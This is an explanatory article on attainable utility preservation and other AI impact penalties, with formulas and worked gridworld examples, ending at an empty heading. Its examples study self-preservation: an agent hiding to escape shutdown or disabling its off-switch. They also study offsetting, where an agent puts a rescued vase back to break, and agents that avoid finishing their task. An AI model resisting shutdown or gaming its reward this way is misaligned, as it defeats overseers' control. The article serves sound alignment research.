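# Attainable utility preservation and the problem of choosing a state abstraction

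## Why a penalty on changing the world needs a description of the world

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for keeping an artificial agent from doing incidental damage while it carries out a task. The agent loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals that it hasn't been instructed to pursue. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the method in *Conservative Agency* (2019). It belongs to a family of proposals called impact measures, which penalise an agent for its effects on its surroundings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps AUP's basic idea but uses other ways of scoring what the agent can do.

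Earlier impact measures compare states of the world, so they need a description of the world that defines when two states differ. Alexander Turner has argued that attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't need such a description. Critics have replied that the choice of goals reintroduces one.

### The side-effect problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designers could subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list everything in a room that a robot might ruin. A reward that covers one aspect of a large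 environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, so the agent will accept major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, defined a side effect on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an impact on the environment that the agent doesn't need for its objective. Breaking a vase is a side effect if the robot could have walked around it. But some irreversible actions are necessary. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that an agent asked to make an omelette has to break some eggs, so banning all irreversible actions would forbid the task itself. They instead subtract a penalty from the reward. With the right weight, the penalty is larger than the reward the robot gains by walking through the vase to save a few seconds, but smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

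A general penalty on changing the world is appealing because it might replace an endless list of specific penalties. For that to work, somebody has to define what counts as a change.

### States, rewards and values

Most of this research takes place within reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience to collect reward. The standard model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states (the situations the environment can be in), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The primary reward is the reward function for the agent's intended task, and it may be misspecified, as it is for the robot with the box.

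Many of the experiments use gridworlds, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) compares to a chess board. The agent occupies one cell and moves to a neighbouring one at each step. A state consists of little more than the positions of the agent and the objects.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. The optimal value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the most discounted reward an agent could expect to collect from there if it acted as well as possible. The Q-value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action $a$ and acts as well as possible afterwards:

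$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the state that follows.

Suppose the robot can reach its goal in three moves through the vase or in five moves around it. The reward for arriving is 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A reward on the first move counts in full, and each further move multiplies it by 0.9, so the direct route is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the detour $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. Stepping towards the vase has the higher Q-value, so the robot goes that way and breaks it.

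The no-op is the action of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Comparing an action's results with those of the no-op distinguishes the agent's effects from things that would have happened anyway.

### Relative reachability

The penalty that Krakovna and colleagues propose measures lost options. They first define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

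$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ when it follows the policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor used only to measure reachability. A state that takes many steps to reach has low reachability, and one that the agent can never reach has zero. If $\gamma_r$ equals 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and in a world without chance the reachability $R$ is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 if it can't.

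Relative reachability then compares the agent's actual state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}}\max\left(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\right)$$

The sum runs over every state $x$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$, which contains $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. Each state contributes the amount by which it has become harder to reach, or nothing if it has become easier to reach. At every step, the agent receives its primary reward minus $\beta$ times this average. The designer sets $\beta$.

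The baseline could be the state in which the agent started, but that choice goes wrong as soon as anything else in the environment moves. Krakovna and colleagues tested it with a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt, on its way to a hungry human. Once the human eats the sushi, states with sushi in them are out of reach, and the agent pays for the loss as if it had caused it. Their agent learned to take the sushi off the belt. The baseline they prefer is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing in place of its last action. (Where effects take time to unfold, they also compare what would follow from each of the two states.)

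Suppose a state records the robot's position and whether the vase is intact, and $\gamma_r$ is 1. After the collision, the robot can still go anywhere in the room, but it can no longer reach any state with an intact vase. Those are about half of all states, so the penalty is about 1/2. Walking around the vase keeps every state reachable, so it incurs no penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the vase breaks on the second move, the penalty lowers the value of the direct route to roughly $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.585$. The detour has a value of 0.66, so the robot takes it.

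Krakovna and colleagues average over all states because checking only whether the agent can return to the baseline doesn't measure the size of the damage. That check gives the maximum penalty of 1 for any irreversible act, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Their example has two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four states are reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking the first vase leaves two reachable states, for a penalty of 2/4, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 3/4.

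### Too fine and too coarse

Those fractions depend on what the states record. A state abstraction, or coarse-graining, is a rule that treats many detailed situations as one state. The dissertation *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as a function $\phi$ from the detailed states to a smaller set of abstract ones. In one example, the agent moves on a grid and $\phi$ is designed to discard the horizontal coordinate and keep only the vertical one, so all the cells in a row become a single state.

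Suppose a robot is in a room with a hundred unbroken vases, and the state description leaves out the robot's position. If a state records which vases are broken, there are $2^{100}$ states. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, and breaking all hundred makes all but one unreachable, so the penalties are 1/2 and very nearly 1. If a state records only how many vases are broken, there are 101 states, and the same formula gives penalties of 1/101 and 100/101. The penalty for breaking every vase is therefore about twice the penalty for breaking one under the first description, and a hundred times as large under the second.

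If the description of the world is too fine, the penalty can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Armstrong and Levinstein observed in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) that every action or inaction has an impact, because particles end up in different places and the differences compound with time. Suppose a state is the exact arrangement of every air molecule in the room. A robot that takes a step stirs the air differently from one that stands still, and from then on it can reach almost none of the arrangements it could have reached by waiting. Everything reachable from the baseline counts as lost, so stepping around the vase gets the same penalty as stepping through it. Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't help, because a large value stops the robot from moving at all and a small one lets it break the vase.

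At the other extreme, the abstraction treats everything as one state. The agent is always in that state and can always reach it, so $R$ is 1 on both sides of the subtraction and the penalty is zero whatever the agent does, even if it burns the building down.

A usable description lies somewhere between these extremes, and the formula does not specify which one to use. Amodei and colleagues noted this problem for simple distance penalties before relative reachability was introduced. They gave the example of a spinning fan, which is constant under one representation and constantly changing under another.

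*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an argument against using physical size to decide which objects count and which can be ignored. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have nudged the Earth very slightly, and that over a billion years the nudge will shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human is trivial by comparison. A description of the world that treats the killing as the larger impact has to contain information about what people care about.

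Armstrong and Levinstein propose choosing the variables by hand. They suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or billions more. Two worlds with the same values for all of these variables count as the same world. They hope that a powerful AI could not remake the planet without changing some of the values. Using so many variables makes each individual choice matter less, but somebody still has to choose. For instance, they exclude the AI's own electricity consumption, since it would differ as soon as anyone switched the AI on.

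Coarse variables don't remove chaos either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that small disturbances can grow until they affect coarse features such as the weather. They add that an advanced system might do better by revising its own features, in which case the designers would no longer control how detailed the description is.

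Krakovna and colleagues also consider a variant of their measure that gives an agent partial credit if it cannot restore a state exactly but can reach a similar one, as judged by a distance $\delta$ between states. The molecules are then no longer a problem, provided $\delta$ treats two rooms with different air and the same vase as close together, so choosing $\delta$ means deciding which differences matter.

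When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put the air-molecule case to Krakovna, she proposed making the representation as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to the human reward function. It would include a vase's colour if people prefer green vases to red ones, but leave out the positions of its molecules if nobody cares about them. She hoped that a household robot trained on human tasks would develop suitable features on its own, but said she had not tried to build such a thing. The criterion seems right as an account of what a good description would be, but applying it requires considerable knowledge of human preferences, and a general penalty was attractive because it seemed likely to need less of that knowledge.

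### Four layers between the world and the penalty

In discussing AUP with Turner, Krakovna distinguished four things that people tend to conflate under the word "state". Each after the first is a function of the one before it.

1. Microstates are the full physical configurations of the world, down to the quarks.
2. Observations are what reaches the agent's sensors, such as the pixels of a camera image.
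3. The state representation sorts observations into groups and treats each group as one state, a macrostate.
4. Features break a macrostate into separate parts, such as whether the vase is intact and what colour it is.

An impact measure is defined on the macrostates, in the third layer, but differences between physical situations can be lost before then. If two situations produce identical pixels, anything computed from the pixels will be the same for both. This is sometimes useful, since an agent that cannot perceive air molecules will treat all their arrangements alike, much as people do. But people also have trouble perceiving some poisonous gases, and they care a great deal whether one is in the room. Limiting an agent's senses to the human level would therefore cause a safety penalty to miss some of the changes it is meant to discourage.

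A state representation has to group together many different images. A cloud passing the window changes thousands of pixels but not the state of a vase in the room. This problem hardly arises in a gridworld, because the programmer gives the agent a short list of positions and objects, and so has already decided what counts as part of the state. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives the need for observable states as a reason why impact measures remain confined to such simple environments.

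The reachability of a state is an optimal value, the most reward an agent could get if it received 1 for arriving in that state and nothing otherwise. Relative reachability therefore tracks one very narrow goal for every state. AUP instead allows any reward functions, which Turner and colleagues call auxiliary reward functions, and penalises changes in how well the agent could do on them. In their first experiments they drew these functions at random. In an interview on AXRP, Turner explained the hope that an agent that stays able to do many different things may also, almost by accident, stay able to do the right one, without anyone having to write the vase into the penalty.

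If that hope holds, designers might never have to decide whether changes to air molecules or vases matter. But a reward function still has to be defined over some description of the world. A reward for blue vases depends on a color distinction that a reward for vases in general ignores, and a reward for a particular arrangement of air molecules seems to bring back the original difficulty. This leaves open whether measuring changes in an agent's ability to achieve goals avoids the decision about which differences count or moves it to the choice of goals.

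## How the attainable utility penalty is computed

Besides the primary reward $R$, the designer of an AUP agent supplies an auxiliary set, a finite collection of reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each one. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect from $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued only $R_i$. The agent never does this. It uses the Q-functions only to measure its attainable utilities, and the penalty depends on how much an action changes them.

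### The published formula

For each auxiliary function, Turner and colleagues take the Q-value of the action under consideration, subtract the Q-value of the no-op (written $\varnothing$), and add up the sizes of the differences:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

They then divide by the total the agent could attain across the auxiliary set if it waited for one step, and subtract the result from the primary reward with a weight $\lambda$:

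$$\text{Scale}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)}\,\text{Penalty}(s,a)$$

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation, reprints all three formulas unchanged.

Suppose a robot stands next to a vase, the discount factor is 0.9, and there are two auxiliary reward functions. One gives a reward of 1 on every step that the vase is intact. The other gives a reward of 1 on every step the robot spends at a window, which is three moves away on the far side of the vase. If the robot waits for one step, the vase function has a value of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The window function has a value of $0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 6.56$, because the robot reaches the window after one step of waiting and three moves. The scale is therefore $10 + 6.56 = 16.56$.

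If the robot walks into the vase, the vase function drops to 1, the reward for the current step. The window function rises to 7.29, because the robot is a step closer to the window than it would have been. The penalty is $9 + 0.73 = 9.73$, or 59 percent of the scale. If the robot steps sideways instead, the vase survives and the window is one move further away, which lowers the window function to 5.90 and gives a penalty of 0.66, or 4 percent of the scale. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in the first experiments, breaking the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.39 and the sidestep reduces it by 0.03, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

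The penalty is divided by a scale because reward functions have no natural unit. If the designer multiplies every auxiliary reward by 100, the penalty and the scale both grow a hundredfold and the robot behaves as before. Adding a constant does change the result. If every reward in the example increases by 1, both no-op values rise by 10, the scale becomes 36.56, and the scaled penalty for breaking the vase falls to 27 percent. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty of some mild reference action, and they prove that neither change then has any effect. These results assume that each change applies to the whole auxiliary set. Multiplying a single reward function by 100 lets it dominate the sum, so a function's size acts as its weight.

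Turner and colleagues loosely interpret $\lambda$ as the designer's suspicion that the primary reward is misspecified. With the scale above and a goal worth 1, $\lambda$ has a practical upper limit of 1. When the agent reaches its goal and the episode ends, it can no longer collect any auxiliary reward, so the penalty divided by the scale is exactly 1. Reaching the goal then yields $1-\lambda$, which is negative for any $\lambda$ above 1, so the agent does better by never finishing its task.

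For more complex environments, Turner's dissertation uses a variant that averages the differences over the auxiliary set and leaves out the scale:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

In the vase example the average difference is 4.86, so with a $\lambda$ of 0.67 the penalty for breaking the vase would be 3.26, more than three times the reward for the whole task. A value of $\lambda$ that suits one version can't simply be reused in the other.

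### Learning the Q-functions

The agent learns all of these quantities from the same experience. Whenever action $a$ takes it from state $s$ to state $s'$, it adjusts its estimate for each auxiliary function:

$$Q_{R_i}(s,a)\leftarrow Q_{R_i}(s,a)+\alpha\left(R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{R_i}(s',a')-Q_{R_i}(s,a)\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the step gives no reward, the best estimate available at $s'$ is 7, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The new evidence is then a value of $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$, and with $\alpha$ at 0.5 the estimate moves to 5.65.

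The maximum in the formula is the value of the best next action for $R_i$, even if the agent takes a different one, so the agent can learn how well it could pursue a goal without pursuing it. It also makes the same update with $R_{\text{AUP}}$ in place of $R_i$, and uses the resulting Q-function to choose its actions.

Early in training, the penalised reward keeps changing because the auxiliary estimates it depends on are still changing. Turner and colleagues prove that the estimates, the penalised reward and the agent's own Q-function all converge with probability 1. They assume finitely many states and actions, an agent that never stops trying every action in every state, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace.

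### Comparing each action with waiting

The penalty uses the no-op as its baseline. One of the two obvious alternatives is the starting state, but that baseline fails because it penalizes the agent for changes the agent didn't cause, as in the example of the sushi on the conveyor belt.

The other alternative baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The agent is then not penalized for changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues show a problem with this baseline, using the example of a vase on a conveyor belt that will break if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for lifting the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase departs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore does best by lifting the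 vase off, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting.

AUP's stepwise baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current state onward. AUP therefore penalizes the effect of each action once, when the agent acts, and never penalizes doing nothing. Once the vase is on the floor, for example, the agent gets no penalty for leaving it there.

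Turner and colleagues treat each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit the correct goal. With the starting state, the assumption is that the world already suits that goal. With the never-acted baseline, the assumption is that processes already under way will make the world suit it. With the stepwise baseline, the assumption is that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people in the same building would.

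Stepwise comparison also removes some offsetting that a designer would want. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. A stepwise agent that looks ahead is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty. Closing the door even adds a further penalty, because it saves a vase that would have broken had the agent waited.

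Waiting can also be dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the coffee would also spill in the crash. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but add that such a default can be hard to define without referring to the task.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an AUP-style penalty as one of five objectives for an agent that should accept correction and shutdown. Its no-op is a purely symbolic action that the agent cannot choose and that by definition leaves the world exactly as it is. The penalty is the average change in the auxiliary scores the agent expects, given its beliefs before and after the action. This works in a single-round game, where Nayebi introduces it. In a world that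 changes on its own, a fixed baseline would again penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause.

### Why gains cost as much as losses

AUP penalises an agent for gaining options as well as for losing them, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses. Penalising only losses seems sensible, since nobody minds if the agent gets better at the correct goal, but Turner and colleagues use the case of shutdown to justify penalising gains too.

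Suppose an agent expects its operators to switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it would collect no auxiliary reward. Hiding somewhere in the factory would preserve all of its abilities, so it could achieve more of every auxiliary goal than if it were off. A penalty on losses alone would therefore not penalize hiding, whereas a penalty on absolute differences makes hiding one of the most heavily penalized things the agent can do. The absolute penalty also applies if an agent that would otherwise stay on switches itself off, because that reduces all of its auxiliary values to zero.

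The drawback is that the agent is also penalised for improvements. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising every difference can hold an agent back from making desirable changes, more than penalising losses alone would. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant that discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. They would want the AI to use it, but an impact penalty discourages this.

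### Delayed effects

Comparing an action with a single step of waiting misses effects that take longer to appear, and it fails in the case that motivated the absolute value. Turner and colleagues consider an agent with an off-switch and one auxiliary function, $R_{\text{on}}$, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. Unless the agent disables the switch during the first two steps, it shuts down permanently.

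With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once has a Q-value of $1/(1-0.996)=250$, the value of staying on forever. The published calculation gives waiting a Q-value of $0.996/(1-0.996)=249$, so the penalty for disabling the switch is $250-249=1$, or 0.4 percent of the scale. Waiting hardly lowers the Q-value because an agent maximising $R_{\text{on}}$ would disable the switch on the second step. (By the definition of $R_{\text{on}}$, the agent stays on throughout even if it waits first, so waiting should also be worth 250 and the penalty should be 0. The dissertation repeats the 249.) If the comparison were with an agent that had shut down, whose auxiliary value is zero, the penalty would be 250.

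To get that comparison, Turner and colleagues use rollouts, in which the agent runs two simulations. In the first, it takes the action and then waits for several steps. In the second, it waits from the beginning. The agent then compares its attainable utilities at the ends of the two. In the off-switch case, it is still running at the end of the first simulation and off at the end of the second, so the penalty is large. Rollouts require a model of the environment, and the version of AUP that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

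How far ahead to look is a further choice. The agents with rollouts in the first experiments compared the two simulations at a single moment, after nine steps. If an agent puts a vase on a belt that carries it off the edge on the twelfth step, the vase is still intact when the comparison takes place. Krakovna and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by averaging over all later moments, with less weight on distant ones. For each source of value $x$ they compute

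$$RV_x(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V_x(s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ steps of waiting from $s$ and $V_x$ is the attainable value. They then compare this figure for the state the agent is in with the figure for the state it would have been in had it waited.

Either way, the simulated agent acts once and then stops. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent evaluating a jump can't account for the landing. A plan that is harmless when completed will look harmful at its first step if stopping partway would be disastrous. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy after the first action, but leave the details to future work.

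### The 2018 version

Turner's first version of AUP, from 2018, makes no reference to states. The agent takes actions and receives observations, and the sequence of both is its history. A utility function gives a history a score between 0 and 1. The auxiliary set contains every utility function that a computer program can calculate, and each function $u$ has the weight $2^{-\ell(u)}$, where $\ell(u)$ is the length of its program in bits. A function with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. (Program length depends on the programming language, which becomes important when the same situation has several descriptions.)

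The penalty applies to each action in a plan separately. For the $k$-th action $a_k$ it is

$$\text{Penalty}(a_k)=\sum_{u}2^{-\ell(u)}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(a_1,\dots,a_{k-1},\varnothing,\varnothing,\dots)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(a_1,\dots,a_k,\varnothing,\dots)\big]\Big|$$

Both sequences are as long as the whole plan. $Q_u$ is the highest score on $u$ that the agent could expect over a fixed number of steps starting from the end of the sequence, so rollouts are part of the definition. Suppose the plan is to open a door, cross the room and sit down. For opening the door, the agent compares waiting for three steps with opening the door and then waiting for two. For crossing the room, it compares opening the door and then waiting for two steps with opening the door, crossing the room and then waiting for one.

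The unit of measurement is the penalty for a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. The designer also sets a budget $N$, and the agent maximises its main utility $u_A$ minus the scaled penalties:

$$u'_A=u_A-\sum_{k}\frac{\text{Penalty}(a_k)}{N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}}$$

Since $u_A$ lies between 0 and 1 and waiting has no penalty, an action with a scaled penalty above 1 is never worth taking. The agent can therefore have at most about $N$ paperclips' worth of impact. If the reference action has no measurable impact, scaling would mean dividing by zero, so every action except waiting gets a penalty of 1.01 instead, which is enough to make the agent wait.

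No computer can evaluate a sum over all programs, so Turner illustrated the method with a small auxiliary set. A robot stands beside a bucket of paint. It can wait, go through a one-way door into a closet, or knock the bucket over, which paints the neighbouring square. There are four auxiliary goals, each with a weight of 1/4: the square is painted, the square is not painted, the robot is in the closet, and the robot is outside the closet. The robot's main goal is a painted square. The budget is 1 and the reference penalty is 1/2, so scaling doubles every penalty.

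| | Wait | Knock over the paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable: square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attainable: square not painted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attainable: in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attainable: outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Main utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final utility | 0 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Waiting leaves all four goals attainable. Knocking over the paint makes the goal of an unpainted square unattainable, so the penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet has a penalty of 1/2, because the robot can't get back out or reach the paint from inside. The robot therefore paints the square and then does nothing more.

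### Splitting an action into smaller ones

In the 2018 version, an agent can't reduce the penalty for a large effect by dividing it into many steps. Suppose a robot takes a key from its hook and drops it down a drain. The robot's attainable utility for some goal is 0.8 if it waits and 0.5 once the key is gone, so disposing of the key in a single action changes this utility by 0.3. If taking the key and dropping it are separate actions, the total change depends on the utility while the robot holds the key. If that value is 0.9, the penalty counts a rise of 0.1 and a fall of 0.4, for a total of 0.5. If it is 0.6, the total is still 0.3, and no intermediate value makes it smaller.

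This is the triangle inequality, $|a-c|\le|a-b|+|b-c|$, and since it holds for every utility function, it holds for the weighted sum. The argument works because the sequence that ends in waiting after one action is the starting point for judging the next. The reference action remains a single action, so the scaled penalty can't fall either. In the 2019 one-step formula, each comparison starts from the agent's current state, so the proof doesn't carry over directly.

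The total can still rise. A budget that suits a robot choosing among actions like "dispose of the key" may be too tight when the same robot chooses individual motor commands.

### Relative reachability as a special case

Krakovna and colleagues write both penalties in one general form:

$$d(s;s')=\sum_{x}w_x\,f\big(V_x(s')-V_x(s)\big)$$

As before, $s$ is the agent's actual state and $s'$ is the baseline. Each $x$ is a source of value with weight $w_x$, and $f$ determines which differences count. For attainable utility, $x$ runs over the auxiliary reward functions and $f$ is the absolute value. To obtain relative reachability, we give every state $x$ its own reward function, which is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. If the agent can receive this reward only once, the highest value it can attain for a state $N$ steps away is $\gamma^N$, which is the reachability of that state. Setting every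 weight to $1/|\mathcal{S}|$ and counting only losses then gives the relative reachability formula exactly.

The condition that the agent collects the reward only once is necessary. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, but an agent that could stay there and collect a reward of 1 on every step would get 8.1. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent can't return to the state within the same episode. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues instead cap the Q-values at 1. This is cruder because it turns 8.1 into 1 rather than 0.81, so the value no longer reflects the distance to the state.

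An auxiliary set of this kind requires a list of states, so using it means facing the difficulties of choosing that list. AUP also permits other, much smaller auxiliary sets. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, while AUP needs one Q-function per auxiliary reward. The first experiments used 30 auxiliary rewards by default.

### What the designer still supplies

To run the penalty, a designer has to settle at least the following:

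- The auxiliary reward functions. If the robot beside the paint bucket had only the two closet goals in its auxiliary set, knocking over the paint would cost it nothing.
- The domain on which those functions are defined. In the published version it is the set of states and actions, so an auxiliary reward can't depend on a difference that the states leave out. In the 2018 version it is the set of histories of actions and observations, and the limit is what the agent's sensors pick up.
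- The weights. The 2018 version derives them from program length. The published formula has no explicit weights, but a function with larger rewards contributes more to the sum.
- The no-op, along with the number of steps of waiting to simulate after it.
- The discount factor. In the window example, a single move towards the window raises the attainable utility by 11 percent when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and by 0.4 percent when it is 0.996. A short-sighted measure therefore makes ordinary movement expensive.
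- The weight $\lambda$, or the budget $N$ in the 2018 version. Turner's dissertation recommends lowering $\lambda$ until the agent does something useful, which is safer than starting low. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be very narrow. A designer who lowers $\lambda$ in fixed steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

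## The argument that impact concerns goals and not world states

AUP doesn't require its designer to choose a measure of how much two states of the world differ, though it leaves many other choices. Turner regarded this as one of the method's main successes. When he introduced the 2018 version, he listed the properties an impact measure ought to have and ticked those he believed AUP had, where a tick meant anything from "probably true" to "provably true". One was "representation-agnostic", meaning that the measure works under any ontology (a scheme of what the world consists of). Another was "value-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on complicated information about what people want.

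Turner's confidence comes partly from the 2018 definitions, which make no reference to states. The agent needs a model that predicts its observations, but no separate account of the objects behind them. To work in the real world, relative reachability would also need a way to infer probable world states from observations, a distance between states, and weights for how much each state matters. Turner also proved that an agent can't change how well it can pursue its own goal without changing how well it could pursue at least one other. If an action makes some high-scoring observation more likely, another utility function also gives that observation a high score. But the proof relies on the set of all computable utility functions. A finite auxiliary set may contain no such function, and the proof doesn't show that the penalty will be large.

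### From effects to goals

Turner first tried to measure effects. Earlier in 2018 he had suggested that impact was closely related to changes in the identity of objects, as when a vase becomes a pile of shards. He then encountered a dilemma. An agent penalized for every effect in its surroundings has a reason to stop other people from causing any. If the penalty leaves out what other people do, the agent has a reason to get them to cause the effects on its behalf. Turner concluded that the problem was the idea of "effects on the world".

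He started again from bad impact, which one might define as a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, and removed the word "bad". Impact is then any change in that ability. This claim about people is called attainable utility theory. Under this definition, painting one car pink has little impact, but filling the universe with pink cars has an enormous impact because little would remain for doing anything else. One event can also have opposite impacts on different creatures. If the sea floods a forest, deer become less likely to survive and fish become more likely to.

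Turner defended the theory a year later under his online name. TurnTrout (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, gave an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People have fairly clear intuitions about how big a deal an event is, and a theory of impact should account for them.
2. If these intuitions measured changes in the state of the world, they would either depend on a person's beliefs about what the world consists of or be indifferent to those beliefs.
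3. They don't depend on such beliefs alone, because an event can feel the same whatever one thinks matter is.
4. They aren't indifferent either, because they break down when new beliefs leave a person unsure what has value.
5. Some enormous changes in the state of the world don't matter to anybody.
6. Changes in people's ability to get what they want explain all of this, and other reasons for caring about objects or states seem to lead back to that ability.

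Alex Turner concluded that impact happens to agents, and that the state of the world matters only through its effect on what they can do.

For the third premise, Turner asks readers to pretend they have no idea what anything consists of, although they can still go about their day. He predicts that receiving a $20,000 bonus would feel just as big to them as it would in their usual state of mind. This is good evidence against the view that people's sense of impact follows the positions of particles. It is weaker evidence against the view that it follows a coarse description of the world, because readers in both cases still think about money, rent and bank accounts. A theory based on changes in those everyday things would predict the same feeling. A commenter called jollybard similarly argued that concepts like "vase" survive a change of ontology because people translate them. Turner answered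 that this was a big part of his point.

The argument therefore depends more on the fourth premise. Turner imagines somebody who reads a physics textbook and concludes that love can't exist because there are only particles. Most people get over this when they realise that valuable things can have parts. Until then, they don't know what they should want. Turner recalls having a crisis of this kind in about 2017, when he was unsure what was a big deal, and says that his sense of impact returned to normal when it ended. If he had been judging impact by comparing world states under a fixed description, the crisis shouldn't have disturbed that sense.

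But one person's memory is weak evidence, and it also fits a mixed theory in which people measure their ability to reach various world states and weight each state by how much they care about it. Somebody who no longer knew what to care about would lose the weights and be just as confused. Turner answers that this is attainable utility theory "with extra steps". That seems fair, but it also means that his theory differs less from a well-chosen state measure than the title of his essay suggests.

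### Whether the stars have changed very much

The fifth premise uses the example of stars that nobody can ever reach. If something jumbled them, the state of the universe would change hugely, but it wouldn't matter to us. In a comment on TurnTrout's essay, Ricardo Meneghin asked how anyone knows that this is a huge change. An infinitely powerful computer might compare two complete descriptions of the universe, but real agents use an internal representation, and a useful one gives no weight to the air that the agent displaces as it moves. Meneghin argued that if an AI's representation gives a lot of weight to humans, changes in that representation provide a useful impact measure without any extra work.

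Kaj Sotala, another commenter, suggests that representations might take this form because people develop concepts by grouping situations in which similar actions lead to something they value. A stack of money fifty steps away is "within reach" whether it lies to the left or the right. Money on the Moon and money at Alpha Centauri are both out of reach, so moving it from one to the other has little impact. Sotala sees the same process in property law. American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height, which caused no difficulty until aeroplanes arrived. Congress then made the airways public, because having to ask every landowner for permission would have made flying impossible.

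If Sotala is right that goals shape the description, Turner is also right to put goals first in the explanation. Sotala's view would also support Meneghin's proposal, because a description formed around somebody's goals already contains much of what an impact measure needs. But an AI's description would form around the AI's own goals. Meneghin expects that description to give people a lot of weight, partly because the AI might need to kill them to achieve its goals. An AI could model people in great detail as obstacles and still have a measure of change that does not correspond to how badly an event affects them.

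### A shell of stars and a yellow wall

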